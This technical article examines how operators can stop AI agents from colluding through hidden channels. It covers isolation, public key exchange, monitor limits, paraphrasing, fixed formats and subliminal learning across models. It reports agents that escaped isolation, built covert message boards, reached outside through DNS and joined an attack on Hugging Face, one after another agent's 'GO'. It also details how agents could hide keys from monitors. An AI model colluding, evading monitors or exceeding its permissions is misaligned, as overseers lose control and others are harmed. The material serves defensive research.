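Rippin and colleagues estimated complete agreement in a similar way, by multiplying the index for each scheme by the index for each of its settings, so a scheme's result was zero if there was even one setting on which no two plans matched. They caution that these zeros aren't conclusive, because a larger sample might have contained matches. Multiplying also doesn't account for the possibility that agents that agree on one setting are more likely to agree on the next, in which case the true rate would be higher.

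There are other reasons not to rely on this result. More capable models generally agreed more often, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. The models had no tools in this test, and Rippin and colleagues expect web search to raise agreement considerably, presumably because both agents could find the same description. The index also covers only one attempt, whereas a real receiver could try several likely settings on the same message. On the other hand, the researchers told the models to coordinate, so the test measures their ability to do so, not how likely they are to try.

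### Which forms of isolation help

**Separate contexts.** An operator can give each agent only the instructions and files its task requires, and give the monitor a copy of whatever two agents have in common. This deals with secrets in prompts and documents, but not with general knowledge, which Schroeder de Witt describes as a resource for coordination in its own right. He notes that methods for controlling access are well developed, but it is much less clear what could control common knowledge.

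Rippin and colleagues suggest adding descriptions of many similar schemes to what the agents can read, so that the obvious choice stands out less. If $k$ schemes are equally obvious, two agents pick the same one with probability $1/k$, so reducing that probability to one in a million would take a million descriptions. The descriptions would also teach the agents about steganography, which makes this an unattractive defence.

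**No common writable memory.** Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested what happens when agents share a place to store notes without being told it is shared. Four agents each received a short arithmetic problem, and two of the problems each required an intermediate result from the other. With a shared store, those two agents both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in an independently built version. When each agent had a private store, the number fell to zero in both versions.

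These agents reused notes openly and weren't hiding messages, but they could leave a key in a shared store just as easily. Some models never wrote anything down, but once a note was visible, at least one agent read another's note in 493 of 501 runs. Removing the ordinary instruction "check your workspace again before submitting" cut GPT-6 Astra's use of other agents' notes from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own section of any store and logging all access.

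Finding every shared store is harder in a real system. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an internal service that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents could post messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

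**Fresh instances.** Two agents that work together repeatedly can develop a private understanding that no operator gave them. In *Despite Instructions*, a receiver with a history of 60 rounds with the sender identified a confidential finding 98.8% of the time. Given the same messages without the history, it was right 26.2% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The history worked like a key that the monitor in this experiment didn't have.

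Starting a new instance removes that key only if the operator does so often enough and carries nothing over. The last eight rounds of history were enough for 95.6% accuracy. The effect also depends on whose history the operator clears. In a simpler version with four fixed sentences, accuracy fell almost to chance without the receiver's history but stayed above chance without the sender's.

Fresh instances still share defaults. When the sentences described weather and the sender matched them to the secret values in the most natural order, from clear skies to thunderstorms, a new receiver got every value right before any practice. A monitor could guess that order too. Four sentences and four values allow only 24 one-to-one codes, so an operator that knows the true values could test every code against its logs.

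Giving each agent its own credentials removes a ready-made shared key and makes it possible to trace actions to individual agents. It doesn't isolate agents that can reach the same service in another way. According to OpenAI's timeline of the July incident, the company rebuilt the package service, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access on July 8. The same day, an agent set up a new message board on the service using requests that needed no credentials.

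**Limits on tools.** Motwani and colleagues recommend limiting agents to a list of approved outside services whose integrity the operator can verify, so that agents can't fetch the same key or instructions from a website. Rippin and colleagues found that agents with tools could build working schemes when told to, while the monitor saw only their messages. They consider monitoring tool use the most effective remedy. An operator that allows code execution should therefore log the code and its output as well as the agents' messages.

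### What isolation costs

Agents that can't see each other's work may fail at tasks that depend on it, as the pairs with private stores did in the arithmetic experiment. In *CoMemBench*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared ways of sharing information in teams of agents, keeping the model and tools the same. Their 800 test projects covered software operation, programming, document search and mathematics, and later steps relied on the results of earlier ones. Giving agents access to more of the team's information could help them get further.

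Broader sharing could also make agents easier to mislead with irrelevant or outdated information. Selective sharing may avoid some of this. *Learning to Share* (2026) found that a memory that stored only selected steps improved the results of agents working in parallel and greatly reduced their running time. Selective sharing also leaves the defender's monitor less to read.

Delegation requires more processing because each new agent needs a briefing. If ten agents each need the same 20,000 tokens of background, the system has to process 200,000 tokens unless it can reuse earlier processing. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that early systems with isolated memories had duplicated work, fragmented context and heavy communication, especially in large teams and on long tasks.

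Servers normally cache the calculations for text they have already processed to avoid repeating them. Cached text gets a faster response, so a user can tell that somebody else has recently sent the same text. Two agents could use these response times to signal to each other, so full isolation requires separate caches.

How much separate caches slow responses depends on how much text different users have in common. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. In a test by *CacheSolidarity* (2026) in which all the repeated text came from different users, separate caches saved no work. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that the separation step added only about a millionth of a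 second per lookup, and that the main drawback was the loss of sharing, for example of a common system prompt.

Some systems reduce this performance loss by sharing cached text that contains nothing private. That protects users' data, but colluding agents could signal just as well with text like this. It is safer to share only text that the operator wrote and keeps in the cache permanently, because a fast response then reveals nothing about what another agent has done.

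## Can agents be stopped from agreeing on a key in public?

Agents that start without a shared secret may still be able to create one while a monitor reads every message they exchange. If their messages contain enough entropy, reading alone can't reliably prevent this. An operator that can change the messages or limit their form has better options.

### How strangers can agree on a secret

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the standard method for agreeing on a key in public in 1976. Everyone, including the monitor, knows a prime number $p$ and a base $g$. The sender picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder when $g^a$ is divided by $p$. The receiver picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get $g^{ab} \bmod p$.

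With $p = 17$ and $g = 3$, the exchange could go like this:

| Step | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a secret number | 6 | 7 |
| Sends a number openly | $3^6 \bmod 17 = 15$ | $3^7 \bmod 17 = 11$ |
| Computes the key | $11^6 \bmod 17 = 8$ | $15^7 \bmod 17 = 8$ |

Both agents now have the key 8, while the monitor has seen only 17, 3, 15 and 11. In an example this small, the monitor can find the sender's secret by trying successive powers of 3 until it reaches 15 on the sixth attempt. With a prime of several thousand bits, no published method can find the secret fast enough on ordinary computers. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is the slightly stronger claim that an efficient observer who knows $p$, $g$ and both transmitted numbers can't distinguish the key from a random number.

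An open key exchange keeps the key secret, but anyone watching can see the agents send each other long random-looking numbers, and an operator could forbid that. To avoid notice, the agents have to hide the numbers in ordinary text.

### What a hidden exchange requires

In *Public-Key Steganography* (2004), von Ahn and Hopper proved that, under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, two parties who have never met can agree on a key through messages that an efficient monitor can't distinguish from honest ones. If the sender already knows the receiver's public key, it can skip the exchange and hide messages immediately. This second result follows from any of several standard cryptographic assumptions.

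For the key exchange, the monitor's advantage over guessing is at most

$$4\,\mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{DH}} + 4\varepsilon n$$

where $\mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{DH}}$ is the best advantage that any program with a similar running time has against the Diffie–Hellman assumption, and $n$ is the length of the prime in bits. The agents also need a public rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each message, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the share of zeros in honest messages may differ from one half. If $n$ is 4,096 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the second term is about 0.00002.

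A defender can try to break the conditions behind this result:

- The messages must always keep some minimum entropy.
- The monitor must have limited computing power. One with unlimited power could work out the secret numbers, so no scheme can be secure against it unless the parties share a secret beforehand.
- Both agents must know that an exchange is taking place. Von Ahn and Hopper describe this as a need for one bit of prior signalling, although agents that always assume an exchange is under way can check afterwards whether it worked.
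- The monitor must leave the messages unchanged. Von Ahn and Hopper stress that their monitor wants to detect hidden messages, not disrupt them.

The public-key version also needs a way to publish keys without arousing suspicion. Von Ahn and Hopper give the example of a government employee who wants to leak a story to a reporter. The reporter can print a public key in the newspaper every day, because only the employee has to avoid notice. For AI agents, a directory set up for ordinary authentication could serve the same purpose.

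### What a well-informed monitor still misses

A passive monitor can't make up for these limits just by learning more about honest traffic. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that knows how the honest sender behaves, the exact distribution of the messages sent, and which attacks to suspect, but not which private record lies behind each message.

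A sender can provably match the honest distribution exactly and still leak private information. The monitor can determine the amount of leakage only if, for every possible task, the task itself fixes either the rest of the sender's private information, so there is nothing else to leak, or the honest message, so the sender has no choice about what to write. Most conversations between agents meet neither condition.

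In the experiment, a small Qwen model read incident reports and sent a receiver messages indicating which of 16 routes each report should take. The reports also contained a private bit that the receiver didn't need. A modified sender revealed this bit in all 8,192 test messages, with a routing accuracy of 98.60%, compared with 98.90% for the honest sender.

Pandey and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a monitor would rate a random altered message as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 means guessing. General-purpose monitors scored near 0.5. A monitor given the sender's method scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. Against another sender, designed to preserve the distribution of honest messages, no monitor without access to the private bit did much better than guessing.

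### How a few changed bits break the exchange

Diffie–Hellman fails if even one bit arrives wrong. In the example above, the sender transmits 15, which is 01111 in binary. If the monitor flips the last bit, the receiver gets 14 and computes $14^7 \bmod 17 = 6$, while the sender still computes 8. The two agents then have different keys and can't read each other's messages. In text, the monitor could flip a hidden bit just by replacing "big" with "large".

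The monitor needs less noise to disrupt the exchange when the numbers are longer. Elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman is highly secure with numbers of about 256 bits. The table shows how many attempts two agents would need on average before both numbers arrived intact, if the monitor flips hidden bits at random and the agents have no error correction.

| Share of bits flipped | Attempts with 256-bit numbers | Attempts with 4,096-bit numbers |
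|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7 | About 3,600 |
| 1% | About 170 | More than $10^{35}$ |
| 5% | About 250 billion | More than $10^{182}$ |

A receiver can also guess which bits are wrong. A 256-bit number with two wrong bits has only 32,640 possible corrections, which a computer can try quickly. Very light noise is therefore a weak defence against the shorter numbers.

In 2009, Craver and colleagues studied the effect of noise in a model they called the coin-flip channel. Each party broadcasts a continuous stream of coin flips and may replace some of them with its own bits, provided the stream still looks random. The monitor may change a small share of the bits, and can hold back a short stretch of the stream while it decides which ones to change. Craver and colleagues found that such a monitor can prevent parties without a shared key from exchanging one.

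Ordinary error correction would be visible to the monitor. The simplest kind sends each bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111, and the receiver takes the majority. But three fair coin flips all match only a quarter of the time. Ten groups in a row would do so by chance only about once in a million, so the monitor would soon notice.

For its bits to look random, the sender has to use all eight possible groups equally often. For a 1, it picks at random from 111, 110, 101 and 011. In three of these four groups, a monitor that knows the rule can change the majority to 0 by flipping one well-chosen bit, so a single flip succeeds 75% of the time. If the monitor flips one bit at random instead, it succeeds half the time.

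Using more coin flips for each hidden bit gives the agents little extra protection. If they encode a bit as the majority of 101 flips, the monitor needs to alter about 4.5 of them on average to change the bit's value. With 10,001 flips, it needs to alter about 40, or 0.4%. Craver and colleagues compare the problem to picking a random point in a high-dimensional ball. Nearly all the ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a small push usually moves the point outside. Similarly, altering a few flips usually changes the meaning of a random-looking message.

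Agents that already share a key avoid this problem. They can add error correction and then encrypt the result, so the redundancy looks random to the monitor. The receiver decrypts the message and then corrects the errors. The monitor can still flip bits, but it can't identify the ones that matter most.

The monitor therefore has to disrupt traffic continuously from the start. If half of the transmitted numbers arrive damaged, two agents that keep trying will succeed in four attempts on average, and the resulting key lets them withstand later noise. Craver and colleagues conclude that only an "eternally vigilant" monitor can prevent the exchange.

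### Error correction that looks random

Craver and colleagues' result covers truly random bits. They left open whether agents could do better with bits that merely look random to any efficient monitor.

Later work on pseudorandom codes made this more plausible. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes codes whose output looks random to any efficient observer and can still be decoded after some bits are changed or deleted. Their security rests partly on the difficulty of learning parity with noise, which means solving a large system of equations when some of the given answers are wrong. The paper mainly applies the codes to watermarking text from language models. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) notes that classic steganographic methods that keep no record of earlier messages fail on unreliable channels, and that pseudorandom codes address this.

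A receiver needs a key to decode such a code, so two agents that don't already share one still have to establish it. In a 2026 paper for FOCS, a theoretical computer science conference, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir studied key exchange that tolerates noise. They proved that, given enough entropy and a cryptographic hardness assumption, even an auditor who knows both agents' models and contexts can't rule out a hidden key exchange by reading their messages.

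The theorem assumes a passive auditor, so it does not guarantee that an exchange would survive a monitor that rewrites messages. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than errors an opponent chooses, as the three-bit groups show. Still, an operator should not assume that occasional small changes will always stop agents that lack a shared key.

### Rewriting messages

A trusted program can paraphrase each message before delivering it, which changes far more than a few bits. In 2023, soon after perfectly secure steganography for language models became practical, *A Perfect Collusion Benchmark* proposed paraphrasing to prevent collusion between language-model agents.

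The effect depends on how much the original wording influences the new version. Suppose each hidden bit has a chance $e$ of arriving wrong, independently of the others. As in the earlier noisy-channel calculation, each hidden bit sent can deliver at most $1 - H(e)$ bits of information. At $e = 0.5$ this limit is zero, so no error correction can help. At $e = 0.4$ it is about 0.029, so the agents have to send at least 34 hidden bits to deliver one. A 256-bit number would take at least about 8,800 hidden bits.

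However, paraphrasing has to preserve the meaning, and agents can also hide bits in the meaning. An agent that recommends three equally good suppliers can list them in six orders, so each list can carry about 2.6 bits. If the order indicates a preference, the rewriter has to keep it. About a hundred such lists could carry a 256-bit number without depending on wording. The operator can prevent this by telling the rewriter to sort equally good options alphabetically, but then something has to judge which options are equally good.

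The rewriter must also ignore instructions in the text it rewrites. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), argues that current agents tend to obey anyone whose text they read. During the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI agent judged the plan "clearly unethical", but changed its mind after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A language model that paraphrases messages from suspect agents could be manipulated in the same way. A simple program with fixed rules is harder to manipulate but can handle fewer kinds of text.

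An operator that knows how the agents hide their numbers can join the exchange as well as disrupt it. In the small example, it could pick the secret 3, compute $3^3 \bmod 17 = 10$, and deliver 10 to each agent in place of the other's number. The sender would then compute the key 9 and the receiver the key 5, and the operator could compute both. It could read every hidden message, re-encrypt it with the other key and pass it on. The exchange that von Ahn and Hopper describe doesn't protect against this, because the agents have no way to check who sent a number.

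Von Ahn and Hopper note that a monitor able to change messages may also detect steganography by watching how the receiver reacts. They give a scheme that resists this, but its proof relies on an idealised hash function and an efficient way to generate honest text. Language models largely meet the second condition.

Rewriting each message requires at least one more pass through a model, which delays delivery. It can also introduce mistakes. Computer code, legal wording and exact quotations must arrive unchanged, so an operator would have to exempt them from rewriting or check them in another way.

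### Fixed formats

Many messages between agents don't need free text. If a receiver only needs to know which of 16 routes to choose, the operator can replace the message with a number from 1 to 16. Pandey and colleagues tested this in the incident-routing experiment. For each message, their interface worked out which route the receiver would have read from it and passed on only a standard form of that route.

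The receiver made exactly the same decisions as before. If the private bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every route, the remaining information about it, in bits, was at most twice the routing error rate. In the test, this limit was 0.028 bits per message, whereas the modified sender had revealed the full bit through free text. At this limit, two agents signalling a 256-bit number one bit at a time would need more than 9,000 messages.

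The guarantee holds even if the sender and receiver share a key, because the interface removes the choice of wording and doesn't rely on detecting suspicious choices. The sender can still signal by deliberately picking the wrong route, but this lowers its routing accuracy, which an operator can notice by checking a sample of decisions.

*How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (Horel, Park and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general reason to control the format. It proves that for any fixed method of hidden communication, someone who knows the method can choose a distribution of honest messages on which it fails, even one with high entropy. In terms of the earlier formula, the defender could allow only messages to which the agents' public rule assigns a 0. But the defender has to act last, because agents that see the new format can look for another method that works with it. An operator that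 doesn't know the agents' method therefore gets more reliable protection from reducing the number of valid messages.

A format also needs a strict gatekeeper. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, found that narrow channels are not enough on their own, and that the rules for admitting messages have to be verifiable, online, deterministic and fail-closed. The gatekeeper should check each message before delivery, always reach the same verdict on the same message, and block any message that fails. For example, if it accepts "route 7", "Route 7" and "route: 7" for the same decision, the sender can hide about 1.6 bits in the choice of spelling. The gatekeeper can prevent this by accepting only one spelling or converting all three to the same form.

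Fixed message formats work well for routing, scheduling and simple database queries. They work much less well for research, negotiation and software design, where agents often have to explain something the operator didn't anticipate. An operator could require fixed formats for routine messages, and rewrite the rest or monitor them more closely. Agents can still hide bits in a form's free-text fields, long identification numbers and optional entries.

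### Fewer rounds and one-way links

Limiting the number of messages may not stop agents from agreeing on a key, because Diffie–Hellman needs only one number in each direction. At one bit of entropy per token, a perfectly efficient sender would need at least 256 tokens to hide a 256-bit number, and many ordinary replies are longer than that. The operator therefore has to limit the total entropy of the conversation, not just the number of messages. If a format leaves ten free bits per message, each agent needs at least 26 messages to send its number, so a limit of ten messages prevents the exchange.

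Fewer rounds help against conventions that agents learn by working together, as they did in *Despite Instructions*. They also help because leakage can grow faster than the number of messages. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a sender has a fresh, random private bit in each round and, if honest, chooses between two messages with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. The sender can leak up to 0.459 bits in one round and 1.099 bits in two without changing the distribution of messages. If it knows both private bits in advance, it can leak 1.394 bits in two rounds.

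If one agent can send messages to another but gets nothing back, the two can't complete an ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchange, because the sender can't get the receiver's public number over that link. A published key is enough, so the operator also has to control directories, websites and shared files where the sender could find one.

Real links often allow more traffic in the other direction than their designers intended. Delivery receipts and any delays the sender can observe both send information back. OpenAI's agents turned their only permitted route out, a package service, into a message board. Green reports that OpenAI later caught an agent reaching a remote chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. He argues that useful agents need a lot of information from outside, and that requesting it also sends information out.

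One-way links are practical when one agent prepares a report for another or only reads from a fixed copy of a database, but not when the receiver has to ask questions or report errors. An operator can sometimes let a trusted program handle these replies, for example by choosing from a short list of error codes, but each code added to the list increases the information that can flow back.

Limits on code execution can make all these measures more effective. Even with 256-bit numbers, a key exchange takes hundreds of multiplications or more, each involving numbers nearly 80 digits long. An agent would normally run a program to do this, and the calculation would show up in the operator's code logs.

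### What happens to honest encryption and authentication

Agents also have legitimate reasons to exchange keys. Encryption protects users' data from outsiders, and authentication stops impostors from giving agents false instructions. Banning key exchange would remove both protections. But if two agents encrypt their messages with a key that the operator lacks, the monitor can't read them, so the agents don't need steganography.

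Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a system that controls access between agents while allowing them to communicate securely. It works as follows:

1. A user registers each agent with a central service, called the Provider. The user sets a policy on who may contact the agent, and the Provider stores public keys for it, including a supply of one-time keys.
2. An agent that wants to make contact asks the Provider, which checks the policy and hands over one of the other agent's one-time keys.
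3. The two agents use Diffie–Hellman to derive a key that only they know.
4. The receiving agent uses this key to encrypt an access token, which expires after a set time or number of requests.
5. The agents then talk directly over TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic, and include the token with their messages.

Syros and colleagues tested the system with agents that scheduled meetings, submitted expense reports and wrote together. It added little overhead and didn't affect how well the agents completed these tasks. Users can deactivate their agents, and shorter-lived tokens reduce how long a compromised agent can do harm.

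SAGA is designed to protect agents and their users from malicious agents, not to stop two willing agents from colluding. The Provider controls whether two agents may start talking, but it doesn't relay their messages or have access to their shared key. SAGA therefore gives every pair of agents in contact the kind of secret that this defence is meant to deny them. The Provider also holds each agent's public keys, which could solve the key-publishing problem that von Ahn and Hopper describe.

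An operator can avoid much of this risk by keeping cryptographic keys away from the language models. The separate program that attaches access tokens to requests could also perform the key exchange and encrypt the messages. A monitor could then read the model's plain text before the program encrypts it. The same program should generate any signatures or random-looking identifiers, because a model that writes these could hide a whole key exchange in them.

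If the operator also wants to rewrite messages or enforce a fixed format, it has to do so before they are encrypted or at a gateway that can decrypt them. A central gateway is easier to manage, but SAGA connects agents directly partly to avoid a bottleneck. With a gateway, every message would take an extra step, a failure could stop all the agents, and an attacker who broke in could read all their traffic.

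This is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. A hospital and an insurer may both want to monitor their own agents without letting the other side, or a common gateway, read internal drafts. Each could rewrite what its own agent sends, then sign the approved version so the recipient can check that it passed through the sender's gateway. A hidden key exchange needs a number from each side, so one careful organisation could disrupt it by rewriting both its outgoing and incoming messages. It would then be responsible for any errors it introduced into the other organisation's text.

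## Does giving agents different models deny them a common secret?

Two copies of one model have the same weights, so they have a lot in common even if nobody gives them a key. An operator can remove much of this by using models from different families, which makes it harder for the agents to invent the same key independently. But agents that already hold a key can still hide messages across model families. Running several models also costs more than running one.

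Common weights can supply three things:

| What common weights supply | When it matters | Effect of using different families |
|---|---|---|
| The same token probabilities | The receiver has to recompute the sender's probabilities | Stops many older schemes but not the newest |
| Similar unprompted choices | The agents have to invent a key or a signal | Fewer matches, except on obvious choices |
| A common starting point for training | One model trains on another's output | Usually much weaker influence, but not zero |

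### Decoding a message with a different model

Many efficient schemes require the receiver to recompute the probabilities that the sender's model gave to each word. Suppose the sender's model gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and the receiver's model gives it 0.5. If both use the same random number between 0 and 1 to pick the word, they disagree whenever the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 10% of the time. Over 50 such choices, the chance that they always agree is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A receiver that can't decode anything after the first disagreement would almost never recover the whole of a long message.

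Numerical nondeterminism can make even two copies of one model compute different results from the same input, so giving agents models with different weights looks like a strong defence against schemes that need those results to match exactly.

Schemes from late 2026 no longer need the sender and receiver to share a model. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) reports a scheme that tolerates mismatched models. Receivers from other model families recovered every test message, but needed roughly two to four times as much text. *Feedback Coding Enables Inference-Time Covert Agentic Communication* (Guo, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme whose receiver needs no model, prompt or token probabilities, only the text, a shared secret and the sender's rules for splitting text into tokens.

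Both schemes depend on a shared secret, so the measures against shared keys still apply. Giving the agents different weights adds only a modest obstacle. If a receiver needs four times as much text, the effect is the same as cutting the agents' message allowance to a quarter. A receiver that uses no model doesn't need the extra text.

Agents with tools might avoid the mismatch. Two agents from different model families could each download the same small open-weight model and use it for their hidden messages. An operator that relies on different weights therefore has to control which other models its agents can run or access.

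### Inventing the same key

Giving agents different weights matters more when they have no key and must invent one. In one experiment, researchers asked a model to encode a short message with a method of its choice, then asked either another copy of that model or a different model to decode it. The encoder and decoder couldn't discuss the method or run code.

When both sides received the same list of numbers as a key, DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded messages from OpenAI's o3-mini just as well as o3-mini did, so having the same weights gave no advantage. This may partly be because o3-mini used the key badly. In a fuller test, where o3-mini had to hide the message in harmless text, it often ignored the key and produced something that anyone could decode without the key.

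The researchers then had the models invent the key themselves by naming a bird species in Latin. GPT-4.1 correctly decoded half of the messages it had encoded, and other models did worse. The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on phrases mentioning one species. This made it more likely to choose that species as its key, and no other model could decode its messages.

A monitor could easily guess such a key, because there are only about 11,000 bird species, or about 13 bits. A monitor with a copy of the fine-tuned model could also prompt it to name a bird. But the result suggests that fine-tuning can give a model a secret that outsiders lack. An operator that fine-tunes one model for all its agents gives them the same secret.

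A short calculation shows what changes when the agents come from different families. Let $p_i$ be the probability that one model picks option $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the other does. If both choose as they would by default, they match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i q_i \le \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2 \,\sum_i q_i^2}$$

The two sums under the root are the rates at which each model matches a copy of itself, so a mixed pair can't match more often than the better-matched same-model pair. Suppose one model picks "robin" 70% of the time and "eagle" 30%, while the other picks "robin" 20% and "eagle" 80%. Two copies of the first model match 58% of the time and two copies of the second 68%, but a mixed pair matches only 38% of the time.

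An agent that knows its partner's model could do better than this. If the first agent knew that its partner usually picks "eagle", it could always pick "eagle" too, and they would match 80% of the time. An operator can avoid telling agents which model their partner runs, though the partner's writing style may reveal it.

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested newer models on a related task. A sender knew which of two words was the target and wrote a description of each. An isolated receiver then had to identify the target from the descriptions, although the sender and receiver had never agreed on a signal. Shirnin and Kudelya used 300 pairs of words and ran each pair twice, with each word as the target once. A pair counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

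When senders could write anything, they often just labelled the target, so the researchers told them to avoid signals that an uninformed reader would notice and used GPT-4o-mini to flag violations. Even with every flagged attempt counted as a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 91.67% of pairs and Gemini 3 Flash on 64%. The other five models scored between 4.67% and 38.67%, some of them below chance. Coordination was consistently weaker between model families than within them.

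The test doesn't show that these signals would escape a serious monitor, because GPT-4o-mini checked only for what a casual reader would spot. The sender also had to convey only one bit per round, so agreeing on a 128-bit key would take 128 successful rounds.

Models from different families also make many of the same choices. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that they often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because answers to the same question tend to score as similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity, although the original study's own pairs passed it two to three times as often.

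Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. Replies about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested, so most choices are probably less predictable.

Two agents could easily agree on "river" as a key whatever models they run, but a monitor would guess it immediately. The more useful keys are choices that one model makes reliably and other models rarely make. Giving the agents models from different families removes many of these keys.

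### When one model's output trains another

Shared weights have another effect when one model is trained on another's output. Conversation alone doesn't produce this effect, because agents that exchange messages don't change each other's weights unless somebody trains them on those messages.

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about owls. It still often named the owl as its favourite animal.

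*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model. But the preference didn't pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, according to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026).

The strength of subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all the weights freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training used a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which allows only a very restricted kind of change to the weights, the figure was 87%. Nief and colleagues had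 concluded that subliminal learning was a side effect of such adapters, but Feng and colleagues also produced it without them by using 500,000 lists.

**Why the starting point matters.** Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original theoretical explanation: training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. A simplified calculation shows why. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its preference. This shifts the teacher's output on any input by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the same original weights and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

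$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \,\Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the input is only a list of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so this guarantee no longer holds.

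In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal mostly shifts a model's internal activity in one direction, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher's calculations, the teacher's numbers no longer passed on the preference. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, which would explain why one model's numbers have little effect on another. In one test, applying OLMo's own direction made that model worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

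Dubiński and colleagues found that more than simple preferences can pass between models with the same base. They trained students on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess, using the teacher's token probabilities as well as its choices. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, they trained a Qwen model on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers counted letters with 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control.

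**Transfer between different models.** In later experiments, different weights usually weakened the effect without eliminating it. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on the same million lists of numbers, generated by a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named it in a few percent, although Llama had never done so in 1,000 answers before training.

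Tang and colleagues compared many combinations of small Pythia and OLMo research models. They counted the students that favoured the target animal more than any control student did, then measured how much these students' preference had grown.

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
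| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares were well above chance. Some individual effects were also much larger than the medians. One student with different starting weights and a different data order gained 61.1 points. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

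Using different models protects less well when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. In this version of the experiment, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models. In 13 of the 30, it passed more strongly than it did from a teacher with the same base model as the student.

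Ordinary prose may also carry signals between model families more easily than numbers do, because it can contain faint hints. Feng and colleagues examined answers that other researchers had filtered to remove references to Catholicism. About one answer in 200 still contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence".

An operator could also miss an acquired preference by testing for it in the wrong context. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when given its training system prompt, but in 0.9% when given a different one.

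Training could give several agents a common preference that nobody intended, and they could use it as a steganographic key in the same way as the bird species. This risk is speculative, but the precautions are simple. An operator can record which model wrote each set of training data and avoid training agents on text from a suspect model that shares their base model.

### What different models can still deny

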